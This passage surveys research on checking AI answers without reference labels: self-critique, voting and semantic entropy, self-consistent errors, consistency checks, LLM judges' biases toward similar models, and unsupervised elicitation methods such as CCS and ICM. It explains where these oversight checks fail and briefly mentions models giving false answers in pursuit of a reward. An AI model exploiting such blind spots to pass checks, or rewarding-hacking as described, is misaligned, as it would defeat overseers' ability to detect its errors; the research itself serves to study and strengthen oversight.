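Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, 10 contain slips and 20 rest on false beliefs. When the model critiques them, it rejects 8 of the slips, 1 of the false beliefs and 3 of the right answers. Of the 88 answers that pass, 67 are right, so accuracy rises from 70% to 76%. But 19 of the 21 wrong answers that pass rest on false beliefs, or about 90%, up from two thirds before the critique. The overseer has fewer errors to find, but most of them are consistent with everything else the model would say. A second critique by the same model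 would probably pass nearly all of those 19 again.

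## Checks for agreement between repeated answers, related answers and different models

Self-critique gives a developer a model's assessment of a single answer. A developer can also check whether several answers agree, by comparing a model's repeated answers to one question, its answers to related questions, or the answers of different models. These checks need no reference answer, but they rely on the assumption that answers that agree are more likely to be right.

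### Voting over repeated answers

A language model usually picks each token at random, favoring more likely tokens, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures make its answers more varied.

Majority voting makes use of that variety. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, set out the procedure:

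1. Ask the model to reason step by step, and sample many responses to the same question.
2. Discard the reasoning and keep the final answer from each response.
3. Return the most common answer.

Voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on school mathematics from 56.5%, for a single response at temperature 0, to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability of the response made almost no difference, because the model gave right and wrong responses similar probabilities. Agreement therefore contained information about correctness that the model's confidence in single responses did not.

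Wang and colleagues explain the gain by supposing that different lines of sound reasoning reach the same answer, while faulty ones reach different answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A vote over 40 samples then picks the right answer more than 98% of the time. But if the other 60% of responses all give the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right one only about 7% of the time, whereas a single response chosen at random would be right 40% of the time.

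### Semantic entropy

Voting works only when a program can tell which answers are the same, as it can with numbers. Sentences are harder, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), proposed grouping answers by meaning first. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method, which gives each question a warning score:

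1. Sample several answers to the same question. The main experiments used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. A language model decides this, and it has to compare a new answer with only one member of each existing group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculate their entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

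semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

When a developer can't see the model's probabilities, the share of samples in each group can stand in for P(group). Applied to ten answers about the opening year of the bridge, which was 1883, that version gives these scores:

| Meaning of the ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All 1883 | 0 |
| Six 1883, three 1873, one 1888 | 0.90 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |
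| All 1873 | 0 |

In the second row, the sum is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1). The first and last rows have the same score, although one set of answers is right and the other is wrong.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers. Entropy calculated from exact wording scored 0.69, P(True) scored 0.70, and a classifier trained on the models' internal states scored 0.69. The grouping step sometimes separates compatible answers. One model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one response and to 1 October 1998 in two others, and the method treated the difference in precision as uncertainty.

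Checking a long text takes an extra step, because a model that writes a biography twice may cover different facts each time. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split the text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The model that wrote the text then answered each question several times. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

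Farquhar and colleagues said that semantic entropy finds arbitrary errors, meaning those where the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. It does not help when a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception, reasons badly in a systematic way, or gives false answers in pursuit of a reward. They argued that arbitrary errors were still a large part of the problem, since semantic entropy outperformed detectors that could in principle find the other kinds too. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment test with distances between numerical representations of the answers. Its score is still low whenever the answers fall into one group, so it also misses consistent errors.

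The literature has no settled names for these two kinds of error. Farquhar and colleagues call the arbitrary ones "confabulations". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for something close to the opposite. In that paper, a model confabulates if it never gives the right answer and never expresses doubt under any rewording, instruction or sampling setting tested, though its wrong answers may differ from one another. "Varying error" is a clearer name for a wrong answer that changes between samples, while a self-consistent error stays the same.

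Kim, Gal and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods of detecting or correcting false answers and found that persistent errors were the hardest to deal with. The correction methods worked much better on errors that some rewording would have fixed. The detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident wrong ones, although readers need less help with answers that already express doubt.

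### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common self-consistent errors are and how well detectors find them. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers had the same meaning by the mutual entailment test, and as a varying error if even one sample differed.

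The boundary depends on these settings. An error that a model makes 95% of the time has a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 samples, so some errors in the self-consistent group would have varied with more samples.

They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The researchers did not establish why, but they suggest that the self-consistent errors may come from widespread misconceptions in the training data. All nine models date from 2024, and the trend may not continue in newer ones.

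If this trend continues, agreement checks will miss a growing share of the remaining errors. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, gives varying wrong answers on 20% and repeats the same wrong answer on 10%. Comparing its repeated answers will miss the last group, which is one third of its errors. If a better model reduces the varying errors to 5% and leaves the repeated ones at 10%, it is right on 85% of questions, but the comparison misses two thirds of its errors. The better model is still safer to use. If right answers never vary, the answers that pass a test of perfect agreement are right 89.5% of the time, up from 87.5% with the first model. But the test removes only 5 errors from every hundred answers, down from 20.

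Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector: the average probability of the answer's tokens, P(True), semantic entropy, and a probe trained on the model's internal states. For a fair comparison, they built one test set in which every wrong answer was self-consistent and another in which every wrong answer was varying, with the same number of right and wrong answers in each. The AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ are typical:

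| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |

On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and both sets of questions. A score below 0.5 means the detector rated wrong answers as less suspect than right ones, which is expected when the wrong answers never vary and some right ones do. This failure follows almost directly from the definition of these errors, because the researchers selected them for their consistency, which the detector treats as a sign of confidence.

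The results for the other detectors are more informative, since none of them compares samples. P(True) uses the model's opinion of its own answer, and a probe can use signals that don't appear in the text. Both did worse on self-consistent errors in every test. The probe still did much better than guessing, so a model's internal states often contain some sign that a repeated answer is wrong. However, the researchers had to train the probe on answers they had already marked as right or wrong.

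The errors of a second model might help, if they are different. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They therefore gave each question and answer to a second model, the verifier, and trained another probe on the verifier's internal states. The combined score is

(1 − λ) × score from the generator's probe + λ × score from the verifier's probe

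where λ is the weight that worked best on a separate set of questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, this cross-model probe raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

Some of the gain comes from using a stronger model as the verifier. The ordinary probe scored 0.825 on answers by Qwen2.5 7B. A 3-billion-parameter verifier from the same series raised this to 0.836, and a Llama verifier of the same size raised it to 0.845, so using a different series helped a little. Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the best value of λ was 1, so the generator's own internal states added nothing useful.

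### Checks across related questions

A model that always gives the same wrong answer to one question may contradict it when answering another. If a model dates the bridge to 1873 every time but puts its fiftieth anniversary in 1933, at least one of those answers is wrong. A developer can look for such conflicts by asking questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then checking whether the model's answers fit that relation. This check can reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right answers, but dates like Anna's would pass it.

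Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for models that people can't grade directly. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any person, but even a beginner knows that making the only legal move can't change who is winning. In about 200 of 400,000 positions with a forced move (0.05%), Leela's evaluation shifted by more than 0.25 after the move, on a scale from −1 to 1. On rotated or reflected positions, a guided search found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

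They also asked two OpenAI models for forecasts of future events, and counted how often the answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation: the chances that an event will and will not happen add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Paraphrase: rewording a question does not change the forecast | 31% | 13% |
| Monotonicity: the forecast 100-metre record, for example, never gets slower in later years | 42% | 16% |
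| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 69% | 59% |

The scale means something different for each rule, so the rows are not strictly comparable. GPT-4 was more consistent on every rule, but much less so on the one that involves four separate forecasts. Telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together cut its negation failures from 11% to 3%, but its paraphrase failures rose from 13% to 17% and its failures on Bayes' rule from 59% to 69%.

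These checks can find errors, but a developer would also like to know whether a more consistent model is a more accurate one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten rules and a range of models from that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit under their market rules is

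−2 ln [√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

This measure is zero when p and q add up to 1, and about 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.6. The researchers counted any higher value as a failure. The reasoning model o1-mini failed the negation check on more than half of the questions.

To measure accuracy, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, on 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 that they generated from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent models made worse forecasts:

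| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

This is evidence that coherence can indicate truth, though the correlation arises partly because better models tend to do better on every measure. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, so the combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU did. The checks on conditional probabilities predicted it considerably better. With so few models, the best of ten checks could have come top by luck, but the two conditional checks ranked highest on both sets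 of questions.

The simpler rules may be less informative because a model can satisfy them without any information about the events. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. It fails the conditional check because it gives two events a 50% chance of both happening, while its other answers imply half of 50%, or 25%.

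The researchers also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini a set of related questions, then replaced its forecasts with the consistent set that would earn the most against them. The new forecasts were more consistent on the rules that the program enforced, but they were not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules. This is probably because knowledge of the world produces both consistency and accuracy, and adjusting the forecasts afterwards adds no knowledge. Rewarding a model for passing consistency checks may therefore weaken the correlation between consistency and accuracy that made the checks useful.

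### Rating judges by their consistency

Newer work applies the same idea to models that act as judges. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, rated 13 judges without using human verdicts. For each of 650 questions, each judge compared every pair among six answers, once in each order, giving 30 verdicts. The first score, instability, is the share of pairs for which swapping the order changed which answer the judge preferred, or whether it called a tie. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't get a perfect score on this second measure.

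When the six answers came from models of very different strength, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an instability of 7% and GPT-5 Chat 14%. When all six came from one model, and so were closer in quality, the figures rose to 25% and 44%. Much of training resembles this second case, because the judge has to choose between several answers from the same model. Having the judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair reduced instability by 16%.

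Judges with worse consistency scores tended to make more mistakes on two benchmarks with known answers, LLMBar and RewardBench 2, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. If the answers have a true order of quality, the ranking score also gives a minimum number of wrong verdicts, which is the fewest that would have to change for all the verdicts to fit a single order. On the harder set, that minimum averaged about 4 of 30 verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-5 Chat.

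Consistency can only be a minimum requirement, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer would have perfect scores on both measures, whatever the answers said. The high correlations show that the 13 judges did not differ mainly in consistent biases like this, but a developer who selected or trained judges for consistency might produce one that differed from the others mainly in such a bias.

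Feng and colleagues also report that people are inconsistent, with an instability of 33% on the harder set. However, they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so this figure includes ordinary disagreement between people and can't be compared directly with the figures for models.

### Agreement between different models

Two models from different companies seem closer to the independent witnesses who make agreement valuable. The question is how often they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong:

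| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models also did, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A wrong option can be tempting for good reasons, and if the official answer to a question is mistaken, two models that know the right answer will appear to share an error.

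Agreement between models is still useful at these levels. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. Both are right on 70, both are wrong on 10, and exactly one is right on each of the other 20. If they choose the same wrong option on 6 of the 10 that both get wrong, they agree on 76 questions and are right on 70 of those, or 92%. That is clearly better than 80%, but the check misses 6 of each model's 20 errors. If the models chose among the wrong options at random, it would miss only about 3.

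Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of how confident the models are. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement one would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

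Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. For example, two models might each put all their probability on one option and be right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were independent, they would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, or 65.3% in total. If they agree 80% of the time, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 means complete agreement.

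Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were right, without reference answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

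Shared false beliefs, one possible cause of self-preference, would also produce this pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed the effect by using one model as the judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of most models that were less accurate than the judge, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of models that were more accurate, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the judge was mistaken.

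Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the increase in similarity. Overseers may therefore come to rely on other models as checks just as those models become less independent. All of these results are correlations, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

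The 9.6% overlap between two models' self-consistent errors does not contradict the agreement rates of 42% and 60%, because the figures measure different things. Tan and colleagues started from all the questions on which one model made a self-consistent error, including those that the other model got right, whereas Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to repeat the error consistently, while the leaderboards record one answer per question. Their questions were open-ended, so the second model could give any number of wrong answers rather than one of three or nine. They also reported only one pair of models, while the leaderboard figures are averages over thousands of pairs.

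An invented example shows how much these differences can change the reported overlap. Suppose one model makes a self-consistent error on each of 100 questions. A second model gets 40 of them wrong, and on 16 of those it gives the same wrong answer as the first. On 10 of those 16, it does so every time. One could report the overlap as 40% (16 of 40), 16% (16 of 100) or 10% (10 of 100). A developer who wants to know how many of the first model's errors will go undetected when compared with one answer from the second needs the 16% figure, which neither study reports.

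### Judges from the same family

Developers often avoid self-preference by not letting a model judge its own work. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether a judge also favours other models from its own family. They used one judge from each of four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and never showed a judge its own text. For each of 194 prompts, every judge compared the answers from each pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts.

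To allow for the quality of the answers, as studies of self-preference also must, Awuni and colleagues tested whether each family's answers received more support from that family's judge than from the other three judges. The answers of all four families did, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Taking account of human verdicts on the same answers did not reduce the effect. Without allowing for quality, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others gave Qwen's judge a bias of 16 points and Yi's none.

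Predictability may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. On average, judges gave each token in those answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. Controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%, though that doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference. Answer order was a larger problem than family, since reversing it changed the winner in 55% of comparisons.

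The study measures preference, so it can't show how often a family's judge accepts that family's false answers, but it does show that the choice of judges matters. Other panels reversed or otherwise changed 18.5% of the outcomes reached by a panel that represented the families equally. Adding judges may not help much either. When Feng and colleagues combined three strong judges, two of them versions of Gemini 2.5, instability on the harder questions was 24.5%, compared with 25.0% for the best judge alone. Kim, Garg and colleagues recommend checking every pairing of model and judge against known answers.

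## Training a model on the labels it finds most coherent

People would most like a model's help with questions that have no known answers. If nobody can tell whether a long proof or a security audit is right, developers have no correct labels to train on, and training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. A pretrained model has probably learned a good deal about which statements are true, because that helps it predict what people write. In unsupervised elicitation, researchers try to draw out this knowledge without human labels, so they need another way to recognise the truth. The best-known methods use coherence.

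### Contrast-consistent search

An early method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), reads the model's internal states instead of its answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from a rule that truth obeys: of a statement and its negation, exactly one is true. They hoped that few other things represented inside a model would obey it. The method has four steps:

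1. Turn each yes/no question into a contradictory pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Have the model read both, and record its internal state at the end of each as a list of numbers.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and do the same for the "No" states. Otherwise the clearest difference within each pair would be the last word.
4. Train a probe to turn each state into a probability that the statement is true.

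The probe has no correct answers to learn from. It learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its probabilities break the rule. If p⁺ is the probability it gives the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the probability it gives the "No" statement, the loss for one question is the sum of two terms:

consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence: [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
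|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The method needs both terms. The probe could reach zero loss by giving every statement 0.5 if it had only the consistency term, or by giving every statement 0 if it had only the confidence term. The first two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one, but they also describe a way to choose without labels.

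On average over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also gave models prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A method meant to reveal what a model knows when its answers are false should hold up in this way, but the researchers did not test models that lie. The prompts also did not mislead most of the models, and prompts with correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused UnifiedQA's drop.

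Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method, did almost as well. It finds the direction along which a set of data varies most. Applied to the differences between the two states in each pair, it was right 70.1% of the time. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often a salient feature, a property of the data that a model represents strongly. But a salient feature may have nothing to do with truth. PCA also ignores contradictions, which suggests that CCS owed little of its success to its rule against them.

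### Other features that pass the same test

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes/no property of the questions. For example, let h be 1 for questions that mention an animal and 0 for the rest, and suppose a probe always gives the "Yes" statement probability h and the "No" statement probability 1 − h. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is 0. The confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, although it answers yes to every question that mentions an animal and no to every other question. The same proof works for any way of dividing the questions in two. Critics of coherentism raise the same difficulty when they point out that incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent.

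The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find one. To test whether it does, the researchers trained probes on the internal states of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, as it read positive and negative film reviews. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, CCS and PCA classified the reviews no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

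Real datasets are unlikely to contain anything so crude, so the researchers also tested prompts that included a character's opinion. Each prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe could get the same result by checking whether the last word of the prompt matched the word in Alice's opinion, so the probes may not have detected anything about Alice's beliefs.

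In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but it did not include her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. This prompt had little effect on PCA's accuracy.

A stricter set of rules might exclude a feature like "Banana", but probably not a person's beliefs. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Farquhar and colleagues expect these beliefs to satisfy the same rules of consistency as the model's own knowledge. A probe that had found Anna's beliefs about the bridge would pass any test for contradictions alone.

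### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked for more than consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for labels that the model can also infer from one another. It takes a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for the way of marking them true or false that has the highest score:

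U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

D is the set of claims with their labels. P(D) is the set's mutual predictability, or how well the model can infer each label from the others. To calculate it, a program hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled claims in a prompt, and records the probability the model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. P(D) is 0 if the model is certain of every label, and falls as the labels become harder to infer. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as "true" labels on two different answers to the same problem. The weight α usually starts at 50.

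Suppose D contains four sums: 17 + 8 = 25, 17 + 8 = 26, 9 + 6 = 15 and 9 + 6 = 14. The developer adds the rule that two different answers to a sum can't have the same label. With invented probabilities, four ways of labelling the sums have these scores:

| Labels, in order | Probability of each label, given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
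| False, true, false, true | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.50 | −2.77 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

The labels in the second row are all wrong but consistent, so a model could partly infer the pattern. They score lower than the correct labels because the model has learned from ordinary text that people call correct sums "true". ICM can therefore often determine which label means "true", which the CCS loss could not. The third row mixes two patterns, so the model can't predict each label well from the others.

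The last row has the highest score, despite two contradictions, each of which the formula counts twice. Identical labels are easy to predict, and a weight of 50 lets that outweigh the penalty. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score did leave many contradictions in practice, so their search also removes them directly:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight, and resolve any contradictions.
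2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, compare every consistent way of labelling the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score of the whole set. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T).
5. Reduce T slightly and return to step 2.

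T starts at 10, which gives the search about a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5. After a thousand rounds, that chance falls to about 2%. Accepting some bad changes early stops the search from getting stuck near its first random labels. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, the final accuracy dropped only moderately. After the search ends, the developer fine-tunes the model on the finished labels or puts them in a prompt as examples.

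### How well the labels work

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on tasks with known answers, which they withheld from the method. The model had to judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), or choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca). In a fourth task, it saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models after they had learned from different labels:

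| Task | ICM's labels | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per example) | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

CCS reached only 67% on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca. The blog task comes closest to the intended use, because people are bad at it. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, while the model that learned from ICM's labels was right 80% of the time. The model was less accurate when it learned from human labels instead.

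The accuracy of the labels does not fully explain these results. Wen and colleagues also made label sets that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and the models learned less from them. ICM's errors are probably consistent with how the model already represents the task, so training on them disrupts that representation less. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why methods like this work.

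Coherent labels are useful even when there is no single correct answer. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to predict how particular groups would answer opinion surveys. When the prompt named a country, accuracy was 71.7% with examples labelled by ICM and 71.2% with real survey answers. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. On both surveys, labels that were equally accurate but less coherent did about eight points worse.

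Democrats and Republicans disagree on many of these questions, yet ICM can find a coherent set of labels for either group, depending on the prompt. When a developer wants true answers, the words "true" and "false" in the prompt have to determine which set ICM finds, and the coherence of the labels doesn't show whether the model interpreted those words as intended.

Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train the assistant. They trained a second assistant using a reward model based on the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. The two assistants had equal scores on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics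 and code, where exact human labels may be most valuable. The scores came from the reward model of another Claude model, so they measure how highly that reward model rated the answers, not how many were true.

The researchers then designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only the preferred one mentioned it. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. A developer might notice this failure, since the model would find no clear pattern that matched the developer's taste, but a strong but wrong pattern would be harder to notice.

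### Simpler methods and larger training sets

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues examined which parts of ICM produce the gains. For each method, they measured how much it closed the accuracy gap between a model given no examples and one given correctly labelled examples. If the first is right 50% of the time and the second 70%, a method that reaches 65% has closed 75% of the gap.

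Putting examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Random labels don't indicate which claims are true, but the examples show the model what kind of question to expect and how to answer it. A second method, bootstrapping, uses the model's answers from one round as examples for the next. Combined with a rule that removed contradictions, it closed 83% to 100% of the gap, or 91% to 99% when the researchers used the labels for fine-tuning.

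Neither method directly maximises mutual predictability, though bootstrapping may increase it. In the forum discussion *unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a researcher who supervised the follow-up work wrote that it had made them more sceptical of the importance of the mutual predictability term. Much of ICM's success may come from reminding a capable model of the task and ruling out contradictions. ICM would still be useful in that case, but there would be less reason to expect it to uncover knowledge that people lack.

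Shrivastava and colleagues also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA result. The consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers to a question had to share a label. One question asks for the largest European city that does not host its country's government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four are wrong, so the rule required them to have the same label. A model that recognised one as wrong could then label the other three correctly without knowing anything about them. Some of ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA therefore came from the correct labels, which the method was supposed to work without.

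They also had trouble reproducing the method. In their run on Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Stopping the search at its best point would require correct labels to measure accuracy against.

Training without correct labels no longer matched training with them when there was more data. Wen and colleagues had used about 2,000 examples per task. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to between 50% and 55%. They did not test ICM itself at this size. They suggest that a small training set mainly draws out knowledge the model already has, whereas a large one adds new knowledge. Labels that the model produced itself add little new knowledge.

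Reinforcement learning without labels has a similar limit. Some developers reward a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples give. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows mathematically that most rewards of this kind make the answers the model already favours more likely. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), this helps when the initial majority answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. A wrong answer that appears in 60% of samples could end up in nearly all of them, and repeated sampling would then no longer detect the error because the samples would agree.

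### When another feature is more salient than truth

The tasks in these studies favoured unsupervised methods. True and false claims were roughly equal in number, every claim had a definite answer, and no other feature was more salient than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removed each of these advantages in turn.

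The experiments used the pretrained models Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Some methods put examples in a prompt, including bootstrapping, a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. Others trained probes, including CCS, PCA and a probe trained on correct labels for the easy task of comparing numbers by size. The models judged every claim without first writing out any reasoning, so the results may understate what a model could do with reasoning. Newer models might also do better.

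The first test added a salient feature to GSM8K. The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. The model could have checked the arithmetic, though some deference to a professor is reasonable. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The loss in accuracy seems to depend on how salient the feature is.

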